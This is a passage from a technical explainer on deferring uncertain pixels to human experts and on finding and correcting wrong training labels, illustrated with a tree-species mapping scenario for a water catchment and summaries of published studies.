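A neural network can't train on this loss directly. A small change to its weights usually leaves the number of errors the same, so the loss gives no direction for improvement. Training needs a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the network one extra output, "defer", alongside its classes. The catchment model would have five outputs that add up to one, and it would defer when the fifth was the largest. The surrogate loss is

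loss = −ln p(true class) − [expert is right] × ln p(defer)

For a pixel that is truly gum, a model might output pine 0.30, gum 0.25, wattle 0.05, other cover 0.05 and defer 0.35. If the botanist also said gum, the loss is −ln 0.25 − ln 0.35 = 1.39 + 1.05 = 2.44, and training pushes up both "gum" and "defer". If the botanist said pine, the loss is only 1.39, and training pushes up "gum" alone, which lowers "defer" because the outputs sum to one.

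Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is consistent, which means that with enough data and a flexible enough network it leads to the same decisions as the joint loss. At the optimum, each class output is the probability of that class divided by one plus the expert's chance of being right, and the "defer" output is the expert's chance of being right divided by the same amount. If the top class in a shaded stand has a probability of 0.60 and the botanist is right 70% of the time, the outputs are 0.60 ÷ 1.70 = 0.35 for that class and 0.70 ÷ 1.70 = 0.41 for "defer", so the model defers.

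The rule would defer the young stands as well as the shaded ones, because the botanist is better than the model at both. The framework allows a penalty for each deferral, which can make the rule selective. With a penalty of 0.12 per question, the shaded stands stay with the model, because deferring them gains only 0.10, while the young stands still go to the botanist.

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can also let a small network concentrate on what the expert does badly. Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with training one model to classify and a second to predict whether the expert is right, then deferring when the second is more confident. On CIFAR-10, with simulated experts who knew some classes perfectly and guessed at the others, joint training was about one percentage point better on average. With only 2,000 training images, the gap was nearly eight points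 (70.1% against 62.3%).

Another test took the expert's answers from real crowd workers' labels. The combined system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.2% for the human answers alone, and the model decided about half of the images itself. The separate models reached 95.1%, no better than the human answers alone.

Leitão and colleagues point out that a classifier trained to leave certain cases to an expert is of little use on those cases, so it can't provide a second opinion and performs badly when the expert is away. If the botanist falls ill, the agency might be better off with an ordinary model trained to identify every species.

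### Learning from past readings without changing the model

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) avoids that problem by leaving the model unchanged. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed it for hospitals that buy a diagnostic model and can't retrain it. It never uses the image, and for each past case it needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the true answer, for example from a biopsy.

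The software uses these records to estimate whether the model or the clinician is the better choice at each confidence score. Usually, cases in a middle band of scores go to the clinician, and the model decides those above and below it. When there are few records, many different bands fit them equally well, so the software smooths the estimates before setting the band's limits. In a test on breast scans with 26 cancers in the tuning data, this worked better than picking the limits directly from the raw records.

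The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two people read each image and sometimes call in a third. When CoDoC deferred to that full process, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The system caught about as many cancers (68.3% against 67.6%), and the share of healthy women it correctly cleared rose from 96.1% to 96.9%. The paper's abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, although the rounded figures above give about 20%.

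The tuberculosis results show that using a model's confidence to decide which cases go to an expert does not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that read chest X-rays from Dhaka. With three of them, it correctly cleared 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points more people than the system alone, without losing a significant share of true cases. CoDoC did not improve the two most accurate systems. To check whether a better rule could have helped them, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral bands and tuned them on the test data, which no real user could do. Even then there was almost no gain, so no rule based only on those confidence scores would have helped much.

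The agency could run the same check with little effort, and stop there if the best rule it can find on its own records, even with every advantage, barely beats the model. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say that training CoDoC typically takes a few hundred examples. For the catchment, that would mean a few hundred pixels, each with the model's score, the botanist's answer from photographs and the species a crew found on the ground. CoDoC handles yes-or-no decisions, so the agency would ask "pine or not?" first and treat gum and wattle separately.

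All of these tests ran on past cases, and no clinic used the system on patients. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar decision model to liver scans and reports 73.7% to 92.0% fewer radiologist readings, but those savings also come from past cases, not clinical use.

### Sending single pixels to different experts

The methods described so far give a whole image to one reader, but a segmentation model may need an expert at only a few pixels. *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends learning to defer to this case, with one or several experts. Its base model is MedSAM, a general model for outlining structures in medical scans.

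They add routing channels, which are extra output layers that give every pixel one score for the model and one for each expert. The highest score decides who settles the pixel. Three additions to the training loss shape the routing:

- A collaboration term raises an expert's routing score at pixels where that expert is right and lowers it where the expert is wrong. It also raises the model's own score where the model is right.
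- A spatial-coherence term trains a small extra network to predict which areas go to any expert, and rewards agreement between that smoother map and the routing scores. It includes a small charge for deferring, so the system doesn't hand over everything.
- A load-balancing term sets a minimum and maximum share for each expert. If the limit is 35% and an expert's average share is 45%, the penalty is 0.10.

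The table shows some of the results with one expert, given as Dice scores. The Dice score is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, as a percentage, so 100 is a perfect match.

| Task | Expert | MedSAM after fine-tuning | With one expert | Pixels deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate (MRI) | Simulated | 86.2 | 97.1 | 4.3% |
| Liver tumour (CT) | Simulated | 59.2 | 91.0 | 0.5% |
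| Kidney (CT) | Clinician | 90.7 | 94.5 | 3.2% |
| Brain growth (MRI) | Clinician | 83.2 | 86.7 | 1.3% |
| Optic disc and cup (retina) | Clinician | 96.8 | 97.4 | 2.0% |

The large gains all come from simulated experts. Tian and colleagues made them by adding errors to the correct mask at set rates for the inside of an organ, the background and the boundary. The expert in the table was right at 98% of boundary pixels and 92% of pixels inside the organ. Real people tend to have the opposite pattern. The radiologists who outlined the lung nodules described earlier, for example, disagreed mostly about the edges. Deferral looks very good when the simulated expert is nearly perfect where the model is least accurate.

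With clinicians' own outlines, one expert added 0.4 to 3.8 points across five tasks. Some of these gains may be too high, because in the kidney and retina data the expert is scored against a consensus that includes their own outline. In the brain data, the consensus comes only from other clinicians, but there are just 39 images.

Adding experts did not always improve the score. In one test on the prostate scans, it fell from 95.2 with one simulated expert to 94.1 with two, then rose to 96.0 with three and 96.9 with five. Load balancing didn't spread the work evenly. Among three simulated experts, one received 8.3% of the prostate pixels and the others about 1% each, and on liver scans nearly all deferred pixels went to a single expert. The load-balancing penalty acts on average routing scores during training, but the workload depends on which score is highest at each pixel.

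Tian and colleagues also tried replacing the most uncertain patches with the expert's answer, deferring the same number of pixels. This did worse in every comparison (92.2 against 97.1 on the prostate scans). But it replaced whole patches rather than single pixels, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from learning the routing.

In these tests, the software looked up the experts' answers in finished masks, so no expert did any new work. A clinician asked to settle 0.5% of the pixels might still have to study the whole organ to place its edge, and the researchers leave measuring the time saved to future trials. *Understanding Annotation Error Propagation and Learning an Adaptive Policy for Expert Intervention* (2026) addresses a related problem in endoscopy videos, where software carries an outline from frame to frame and has to learn when to ask for a correction.

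At 10 m resolution, routing pixels individually would probably also send the botanist many mixed pixels from stand boundaries. Removing these first, as in the earlier sorting step, would leave the botanist more time for whole stands.

### Uncertainty scores against learned deferral

Learned deferral needs expert answers and extra training, so it should outperform a plain uncertainty threshold to be worth using. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) found that it didn't in their tests. They compared two learned methods with five uncertainty scores, using 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For each method, they deferred a growing share of the images and measured accuracy on the rest, giving equal weight to images with and without glaucoma.

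Accuracy on the remaining images should rise as a method defers the hardest ones. With the two learned methods, it rose at first but fell once they had deferred about 15% of images in one case and 40% in the other. The method that trains in two stages had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. The learned methods were also hard to control, because a slight change in the penalty for deferral could greatly change how many images they deferred.

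Three of the five uncertainty scores worked as intended, including the simplest, which uses one network's own probabilities. The best was SWAG, which draws several versions of the network from its weights during training. Dropout did badly, with accuracy falling as more images were deferred. The uncertainty scores also made it hard to control how many images were deferred, because most scores were close to zero and a tiny change in the threshold could suddenly defer everything. When the researchers added noise or blur to the images, SWAG again did best and the learned methods became less reliable.

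The study doesn't include an expert, which matters for the agency. It scores each method by the model's accuracy on the images it keeps. By that measure, the threshold rule would also win in the catchment example. Deferring the shaded stands leaves the model with pixels it gets right 80% of the time, and deferring the young stands leaves it with pixels it gets right 60% of the time, yet deferring the young stands gives more correct answers once the expert's are counted. The study is good evidence that learned deferral can be fragile, but it can't show which method makes the best use of a particular person. Wundram and Baumgartner note that they tested only two learned methods on one dataset. They also classified whole images rather than pixels.

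Other results are mixed. The two-stage method from *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) deferred 36% of patients in a chest X-ray test, compared with 69% for an earlier learned method, and was equally accurate. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learned deferral on real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The standard version scored 92.0%, as did the model alone, and the radiologists scored 91.9%.

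A version that could also hand over a case together with the model's suggestion reached 97.5%. The small network behind that result did just as well when it was given only the disease in question, without the image or the model's output. Simple training losses also beat a more formal surrogate loss in this test. The agency's equivalent would be a short list of the species that the botanist identifies better than the model, which requires no deep learning.

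Simple thresholds also have some support from a study with real physicians. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a model read chest X-rays for signs of a severe lung condition and passed uncertain cases to a physician. Accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 84.7% for the model alone and 80.8% for the physician alone, though the uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap. For the agency, a threshold is a reasonable first rule, and the botanist's record for each species is a reasonable second one. A trained router would have to beat both on pixels it was not trained on.

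### Limited expert time

Learning to defer, as described so far, sends a pixel to the expert whenever the expert is more likely to be right. With 50,000 flagged pixels and one botanist, that rule is useless unless the agency also counts the hours. It can rank pixels by

value = (expert's accuracy − model's accuracy) × cost of an error ÷ minutes needed

A pixel in a young stand that takes three minutes to settle has a value per minute of 0.15 × 1 ÷ 3 = 0.05. A shaded pixel that takes ten minutes has a value of 0.10 × 1 ÷ 10 = 0.01. If the shaded pixel is beside the water intake, where an error matters five times as much, its value rises to 0.05, the same as the pixel in the young stand. The botanist works through the pixels from highest value to lowest until the time runs out.

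When several experts have limited time, choosing the best one for each pixel separately can waste the strongest expert's time. Suppose a botanist and a ranger can each visit one stand. At the roadside stand, the botanist is right 95% of the time and the ranger 90%. At the ridge stand, the botanist is right 85% of the time and the ranger 55%. The botanist is better at both, but sending the botanist to the roadside and the ranger to the ridge gives 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.50 expected correct answers, while swapping them gives 0.85 + 0.90 = 1.75. Leitão and colleagues criticised the learned methods of the time for choosing an expert for each case without regard to the other cases.

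Later work has started to include workload limits. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes one such method, by Nguyen and colleagues, and gives tired and overworked experts as a reason for the limits. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulates an expert whose accuracy changes over the working week. A botanist who has looked at 200 similar photographs by Friday afternoon is probably less accurate than on Monday, so the agency should record the time of each answer along with the answer.

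### Few recorded expert decisions

The standard training method needs the expert's answer for every training example, which is far more answers than an expert gives in normal work. In the crowd-worker test above, Mozannar and Sontag used expert answers for only 5,000 images. They trained a small model to predict whether the expert would be wrong, and used its predictions for the 50,000 images without answers. This is easier than predicting the expert's answer, and it is enough because the loss depends only on whether the expert was right.

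In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) used as few as 20 answers per expert by training one model on ten experts together, so that it could learn how experts tend to differ. Accuracy quickly approached that of a system trained on every expert's full set of answers. But all ten experts were simulated, and each was always right on certain classes and always wrong on the others, which is much easier to learn from 20 examples than a real botanist's habits. If a real expert is right 85% of the time, an estimate of that accuracy from 50 pixels has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is as large as the difference between the gains of 10 and 15 points in the catchment example.

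Which pixels the expert has labelled matters as much as how many. Leitão and colleagues warn that filling in an expert's missing answers fails if the recorded ones are not a random selection, and an existing deferral system records answers only for cases that were difficult for the model. If the botanist has labelled only shaded stands, the records can't show how well the botanist does in young stands, where the agency would gain most. Giving the botanist a few dozen random pixels each season, mixed in with the deferred ones, would fill that gap.

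### When the expert and the model make the same mistakes

Deferral can only correct a pixel where the model is wrong and the expert is right. A small table of past cases shows how many there are. Suppose the agency has 200 random pixels with a model answer, a botanist's answer from photographs and a species confirmed on the ground:

| | Botanist right | Botanist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 130 | 20 |
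| Model wrong | 30 | 20 |

The model is right at 150 pixels and the botanist at 160. Both are wrong at 20, so even a rule that always chose the better answer would be right at only 180, at most 30 more than the model alone. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong at only about 10 pixels. Shared errors are likely when both work from the same kind of image, because a shadow that hides the bark from the satellite may hide it from the aerial camera too.

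Human and model errors also overlap outside mapping. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people answered questions about AI safety with 62.5% accuracy, and a language model answered them with 65.3% accuracy. Their errors had a correlation of 0.41, and always picking the better answer would have raised accuracy to 78% to 79%. The errors of two language models had a higher correlation, 0.60, so people complemented the model better than a second model did. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that human and model errors also tend to coincide in forecasting tasks, and its theory predicts little or no benefit from combining human and model answers when they do.

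Better evidence for the expert can reduce the overlap. The American radiologists in one of the CoDoC tests could consult three-dimensional breast scans as well as ordinary mammograms. The agency could give its botanist photographs from the flowering season, when wattle is bright yellow, or a leaf sample that a ranger collects on a normal patrol. Either might help the botanist correctly label some of the 20 pixels that the botanist and the model both get wrong, which would make those pixels worth deferring. The others need a visit, and if the crew can't reach them before Monday, the map should mark them as unresolved so that the clearing team checks the trees on arrival.

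## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Botanists, field crews and old surveys supply some wrong labels, and the model trains on them. *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking* (Nogueira, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. The water agency could recheck its 800 training pixels in about two days. But suppose a forestry department also offers the agency an old stand map with 50,000 outlined patches (an invented figure). At one minute each, checking them all would take more than 800 hours, so the agency would have to choose which labels to check.

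### Confident disagreement

An old survey point labelled "pine" appears to stand among gums. To test the label, the analyst trains a model without that point and then uses it to predict the point's class. If the model gives gum 0.93 and pine 0.04, the label is worth checking. The analyst leaves the point out because a neural network can memorise wrong labels, so a model trained on the point might predict pine with near certainty. Cross-validation tests every label this way without training a separate model for each.

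High uncertainty more often means that the image is ambiguous. A second point labelled "pine" might get probabilities of 0.48 for gum and 0.45 for pine. Its entropy is about 0.95 nats, against 0.32 for the first point, so a reviewer working in order of entropy would see this ambiguous point first. Ranking by one minus the probability of the current label is better for finding wrong labels, because it puts the first point (0.96) ahead of the second (0.55).

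| | Model agrees with the label | Model disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Keep the label, but check a few at random | Review this label first |
| **Low confidence** | Keep the label | Review if time allows, and accept "can't tell" as an answer |

Ranking disagreements by the model's confidence is simple and works well. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) collected a large set of real label errors by relabelling four collections of photographs, with at least 11 people judging each object. The ranking beat three specialised methods on all four. On KITTI, a set of driving images, 57% of the candidates at the best threshold were real errors, and they included 62% of all the errors. On Cityscapes, the figures were 28% and 44%. Most errors were objects that the original annotators had missed, so the results may differ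 for maps, where the usual error is a wrong class.

### Confident learning

A single confidence threshold treats all classes alike, although a model may be routinely less sure of gum than of pine. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang addressed this in *Confident Learning* (2019), which estimates how many labels of each class really belong to another. In the catchment, it would work like this:

1. The analyst gets class probabilities for every labelled pixel from a model that did not train on it.
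2. Each class gets its own threshold, the average probability that the model gives the class across pixels with that label. Suppose this is 0.85 for pine and 0.60 for gum.
3. The software counts how many pixels with each label pass each class's threshold. A pixel labelled "pine" with gum at 0.65 counts as a probable gum. Suppose that 120 of the 200 pixels labelled "pine" pass the pine threshold, 12 pass the gum threshold and the rest pass neither.
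4. The software scales the counts up to all 200 labels. Since 12 ÷ 132 is 9%, about 18 of the pine labels are probably gum. The analyst reviews the 18 where gum's probability exceeds pine's by the most.

*An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification* (Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher, 2026) tested confident learning and two other methods on satellite and aerial images with one label each. The study changed 10% to 70% of the labels and checked which changes each method found. Precision (the share of flagged labels that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that were flagged) both ranged from 0.4 to 1. The methods did best when errors were spread over many classes and worst when a class was mostly confused with one or two others. When errors of this second kind were common, cleaning sometimes failed to lower the share of wrong labels.

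The agency's errors are likely to be concentrated in one wrong class. If 40 of 100 gum stands have wrong labels spread evenly over three other classes, the correct label still outnumbers each wrong one by 60 to about 13. If all 40 are labelled pine, the ratio is only 60 to 40, and the model has much less evidence that pine is the error.

Flagged labels also need a human check before anyone changes them. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch between the label errors that confident learning flagged and those that people recognised.

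### From pixels to patches

In a segmentation mask, labels and model predictions tend to differ along every outline, so a list of suspicious pixels is mostly edge pixels. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets* (Rottmann and Reese, 2022) therefore compares whole patches, which are groups of touching pixels that the model assigns to the same class. A second, smaller model uses each patch's shape and average uncertainty to estimate the probability that the patch is correct. If that probability is high but the labels show nothing of that class there, the patch goes to a reviewer.

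To measure how much work this saves, they removed 381 objects from the labels of half the Cityscapes validation images and looked for them in three ways:

| What the reviewer checks | Patches to check | Removed objects found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every labelled patch above a minimum size | 18,418 | 381 (assumed) | 2.1% |
| Every patch where model and labels disagree | 2,411 | 271 | 11.2% |
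| Disagreements where the model is probably right | 296 | 185 | 62.5% |

The segmentation model in this test had trained on clean labels. When its training labels had the same rate of missing objects, the method found 208 of the 381, but precision fell to 49%. Rottmann and Reese also searched for real errors in several public datasets and checked the 200 most suspicious patches in each, of which between 47.5% and 67% were definite errors. The method can't find labels for objects that don't exist, because it starts from the model's patches, not the labels.

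Outlines can also be partly wrong. Nogueira and colleagues rank whole images by how far the labels differ from the model's prediction, so annotators can redraw the worst ones first. In one version, ten models vote on each pixel, and the images where the vote overlaps least with the label rank as the worst. They tested this version on 5,000 satellite image tiles of buildings, after shifting, rotating, resizing or deleting outlines, and it ranked the tiles better than two established methods. An old stand map that is 20 m out of position would have similar errors.

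### Training a detector on inserted errors

If the labels are fairly clean, an analyst can create errors on purpose and train a model to find them. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) gave each labelled object a 20% chance of an error, which meant deleting the object, changing its class or adding a false object elsewhere in the image. The detector learned to outline these errors from the photograph, the altered labels, an ordinary model's prediction and a map of where the labels and prediction differ.

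On Cityscapes images with 3,106 inserted errors, the detector found 95.8% of the errors with a precision of 40.2%. Rottmann and Reese's method found 33.1% with a precision of 18.2%, although it could not detect the added objects, which were about a third of the errors. On real errors, the detector found 70.4% with a precision of 6.6%.

Precision fell mostly because real errors are rare. The detector raised almost as many false alarms with the inserted errors (4,423) as with the original labels (4,568). But the original labels contained only 459 known errors, so even if the detector had found 95.8% of them, its precision would have been about 9%. The agency would see a similar drop if it tested a detector on a map with 20% inserted errors and then applied it to a map where 2% of patches are wrong.

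The real-error figures are uncertain. Penquitt and colleagues compiled the 459 errors by reviewing candidates from the two methods they were comparing, so errors that both methods missed don't count against either. Some of the false alarms may be real errors that nobody has confirmed.

The detector worked slightly better without the photograph as input, so it seems to learn mainly from the differences between the labels and the ordinary model's prediction. It would therefore probably miss a labelling error that the ordinary model repeats.

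### What the reviewer's time buys

Suppose the agency uses a ranking to pick 1,000 candidate patches from the forestry map, and 40% of them are wrongly labelled. At one minute per patch, a reviewer finds 400 errors in about 17 hours. If 2% of all patches are wrongly labelled, a reviewer checking patches at random would have to look at about 20,000 to find 400 errors, which would take about 333 hours.

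Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most when few candidates are wrong. The table assumes that a reviewer judges 90% of patches correctly and replaces a correct label with a wrong one in the other 10%.

| 1,000 patches from | Share wrong | Minutes per error found | Labels fixed | Labels spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good ranking | 40% | 2.5 | 360 | 60 | +300 |
| A ranking with the precision of the inserted-errors detector on real errors | 6.6% | 15 | 59 | 93 | −34 |
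| Random choice | 2% | 50 | 18 | 98 | −80 |

With two classes, review improves the labels only if the share of wrong labels among the candidates is higher than the reviewer's own error rate. That share falls as reviewers move down a ranked list, so they could stop when errors become rare. Requiring a second person to agree before anyone changes a label would prevent most mistaken changes to correct labels.

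Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) concluded in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* that low-quality review can add more errors than it removes. They asked 11 people "Is it a pedestrian?" about each box they reviewed in the KITTI images, which took 38 seconds in total per box and introduced several hundred new errors. Splitting the question in two (is it a real human, and what is the person doing?) and collecting more answers for disputed boxes took longer but introduced far fewer errors.

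Automatic candidates also limit what a reviewer can find. Under the study's main settings, up to 44% of the missing pedestrians never appeared among the candidates. The share rose to 66% when the count included smaller pedestrians.

### Combining human and automatic correction

Correcting 400 patches by hand leaves the other patches unchecked. *A2LC* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses each human correction to fix similar labels automatically. Its initial labels come from software that outlines and names objects without human annotation, so many are wrong. The paper counts human effort as one click per outlined mask, whatever the mask's size or difficulty.

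For every pixel, the selection score starts with one minus the probability that the current model gives to the current label. The software multiplies this by a weight that is larger for rare classes:

weight = (pixels in the rarest class ÷ pixels in this class)^(D³)

D measures how unevenly the current labels divide the pixels among classes. If all classes are equally common, D is zero and every weight is 1. If the labels on the agency's pixels are 70% other cover, 18% pine, 10% gum and 2% wattle, D is 0.52 and the weights are 1 for wattle, 0.74 for pine and 0.61 for other cover. If the model gives each current label a probability of 0.2, the scores are 0.80, 0.59 and 0.49 respectively. The software adds up the scores over each mask, counting pixels typical of the mask more heavily, and people check the masks with the highest totals.

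The weight depends on the current label, so this rule is good at finding pine labelled "wattle" but less suited to finding wattle labelled "pine", which may be the error the agency cares about most.

A small network then trains on the masks that people have checked and predicts the class of the remaining masks. It changes a label only if its confidence is at least 0.99 and neither the old nor the new class is rare. The main model retrains on the updated labels, and the next round begins.

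Jeon and colleagues tested the method on Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, with simulated annotators who always gave the right answer. The table shows label quality, measured as mIoU against the true masks, after one round with 50,000 clicks on Cityscapes or 5,000 on Pascal VOC.

| How the software chose what to check | Cityscapes | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 50.7 | 58.6 |
| Random | 63.8 | 68.8 |
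| Entropy | 58.1 | 60.0 |
| Margin | 62.7 | 58.7 |
| One minus the current label's probability, by pixel | 61.5 | 59.3 |
| The same score added up over each mask | 79.0 | 87.3 |
| The same sum with the rare-class weight | 84.9 | 87.2 |

Entropy and the margin did worse than random choice, which supports treating uncertainty and label errors as separate things. But the label's own probability also did worse than random when the software scored single pixels. Adding up the scores over whole masks made the largest difference. The rare-class weight helped only on Cityscapes, where some classes are much rarer than others.

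The paper reports that, over five rounds with the same total clicks, label quality was 27.23% higher than with an earlier correction method on Cityscapes (85.3 against 67.0) and 14.30% higher on Pascal VOC (88.1 against 77.1). The accuracy of models trained on those labels improved by less, to 70.5 from 58.6 on Cityscapes and to 68.4 from 65.5 on Pascal VOC.

The automatic step is useful but error-prone. In one Cityscapes round, it changed 22,105 masks and raised the share with the right label from 19% to 61%. On Pascal VOC, 82% of the changed masks were right afterwards. Since nearly all of these masks had wrong labels before, the changes did little harm. If the agency applied the same step to a map that is 98% correct, most of the labels it could change would already be right, and its errors could do serious damage.

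### Labels that no reviewer can settle

Some labels stay uncertain no matter how carefully people review them. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (2026) gives an example from the Copernicus Emergency Management Service, which maps floods from satellite images. The annotators left cloud-covered ground unmarked, although the flood continued under the clouds. Reviewers can't tell from the image alone where the water ended.

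Other doubts come from how a class is defined. *Mapping and Classification of Trees Outside Forests using Deep Learning* (2025) separates forest from smaller groups of trees at 0.5 hectares, so a wood of about that size could reasonably go in either class. The paper attributes part of the measured confusion between neighbouring classes to such cases. A written rule, such as "if in doubt, use the smaller class", at least makes the labels consistent.

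When annotators lack the evidence to choose a label, forcing them to choose records a guess as if it were a fact. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) suggests offering "in-between" labels, which also help the team collect difficult cases and work on them separately. Another option is to ask several people and keep the shares of their answers as a soft label. If six of ten botanists say pine and four say gum, the soft label is 0.6 pine and 0.4 gum. Estimating these shares precisely takes a lot of work. Even with 11 answers per box, the 95% confidence intervals in the pedestrian study were about 0.41 wide on average.

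Collecting more answers helps only when the disagreement is random. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) separates an annotator's systematic bias from that annotator's variation between attempts. If a surveyor always records young gum as pine, asking the same surveyor again gives the same wrong answer. Training the surveyor, or checking a few answers with ground visits, would help more.

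In *Uncertainty-Aware Annotation for Reliable Tree Cover Monitoring from Satellite Imagery* (2026), Wölk, Degenhardt and colleagues at the University of Göttingen tested how to handle doubtful labels when mapping trees in Madagascar. Annotators could mark an object as "uncertain", because small trees and shrubs can look alike from space. Auxiliary models then estimated the probability of each class for the uncertain areas, and the main model trained on those probabilities along with the definite labels.

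The usual training loss shows why soft labels can help. Suppose the auxiliary models give an object a probability of 0.6 for tree and 0.4 for shrub, and the main model predicts the same. With the soft label, the loss is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67, the lowest possible value, so training doesn't change the prediction. With a forced label of "tree", the loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and falls towards zero as the predicted probability of tree approaches 1, so training makes the model overconfident.

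The Göttingen researchers also trained models independently and checked whether they produced similar maps and tree counts. The university's announcement reports higher accuracy and more stable results, but doesn't give the size of the gains. Stability is useful for monitoring because changes on the map should reflect changes on the ground, not a new training run. Models that produce similar results can still be inaccurate, particularly if they share the same auxiliary probabilities.

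### Correcting labels towards the model's mistakes

If an old survey recorded every gum stand in one valley as pine, leaving out one point won't expose the error, because the other points from that survey still train the model to predict pine there. The model's confident predictions then match the wrong labels, so ranking disagreements won't find them. Leaving out the whole survey would be a fairer test, as would visiting a few dozen randomly chosen points where a confident prediction matches the label.

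The opposite mistake affects rare classes. If the model was trained on only a handful of wattle stands, it may confidently predict gum where the wattle label is correct. A reviewer who accepts the prediction removes one of the few wattle examples, and the next model will predict gum for wattle even more confidently. Jeon and colleagues ban automatic changes to rare classes to prevent this. The agency could also require a flower photograph or a ground visit before anyone removes a wattle label, and keep the old label on file so that it can undo a bad correction.

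### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

Showing reviewers the model's answer saves time but can influence their own. For some objects in the four relabelled collections, Penquitt and colleagues collected answers both with and without a suggested class. Suggesting a class raised its share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and by 7.0 points on Pascal VOC. There was no such effect on KITTI. The bias therefore seems to depend on how hard the classes are to tell apart, and pine and gum are probably hard.

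Reviewers also vary in how many errors they catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-generated annotations of emission tables tended slightly to report too few errors, which reduced their work. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, because they left fewer errors uncorrected. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, annotators accepted 24% of the model's suggested segments unchanged, edited the rest and deleted none. The edits suggest that annotators were paying attention, though they may still have been adjusting the model's answer instead of forming their own.

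The effect may be strongest in the places that an uncertainty map selects. *Mapping Woody Vegetation from Multi-Source Imagery and Prediction Fusion* (2026) describes a project that sent operators up to 100 of the most uncertain image patches per scene, with the model's predictions already filled in. This is efficient, but the operators start from the model's answer where it is least reliable. The agency's reviewers could instead name the species from the photograph before they see either the old label or the prediction. If that takes too long, the agency could at least measure the bias by hiding the prediction for a random tenth of the patches.

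### Errors in test labels

Wrong labels in the test set distort the measured accuracy. When Penquitt and colleagues tested object detectors against labels they had corrected, most scores changed but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. KITTI was an exception, where one detector trained on the original labels fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while a general-purpose detector rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. Much of that change probably comes from small or distant objects that the original annotators had deliberately left out.

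Correcting only the test labels that disagree with the model inflates its measured accuracy. Suppose the model's map matches 160 of 200 test labels, for an accuracy of 80%. A reviewer checks the 40 disagreements, finds that the map was right in 10 of them and raises the accuracy to 85%. But if the map and the label are both wrong at 8 of the other 160 points, the true accuracy is 81%. The reviewer should therefore check all 200 labels, or at least the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, without seeing the map.

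## Running the rounds and testing them against random selection

Suppose the water agency moves on to a neighbouring catchment next season. It has no labels there and can pay for 500, which a colleague will collect from aerial photographs. The analyst has to decide how many pixels to label before using uncertainty scores to choose the rest, and how to test whether choosing by uncertainty was worth the extra effort.

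### The first labelled set

A model trained on very few labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly, so selecting by uncertainty can work worse than selecting at random. This is called the cold-start problem. In *Active learning for efficient annotation in precision agriculture*, van Marrewijk, Dandjinou and colleagues (2024) found that with 50 labelled photographs of sugar beet and weeds, random selection was significantly better than two rules based on model disagreement. In *Best Practices in Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation*, Mittal, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found that random selection did best on the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC when they labelled 2% of the images at the start and 2% more in each round.

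The first set should therefore not depend on uncertainty scores. In *nnActive*, a large comparison of active learning methods on 3D medical scans, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) used a fifth of each labelling budget for the first set and made sure that every class appeared in at least two of the labelled blocks. For the agency, a fifth is 100 labels. If wattle covers 2% of the new catchment, 100 random pixels would include only about two of wattle. The analyst could place 60 labels at random and 40 in stands that rangers already know, with at least ten for each species.

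### Round size, retraining and the log

The other 400 labels could go into four rounds of 100 or eight rounds of 50. Lüth and colleagues tested rounds of half, the same and double their usual size for a fixed total budget. Smaller rounds tended to give better final models and were never significantly worse. The benefit was larger for rules that take the highest scores, because these rules pick many similar blocks at once, and a small round wastes fewer labels before the model updates. Halving the round size doubles the number of training runs, but a random forest retrains in minutes, so the agency can use small rounds if its colleague doesn't mind frequent short sessions.

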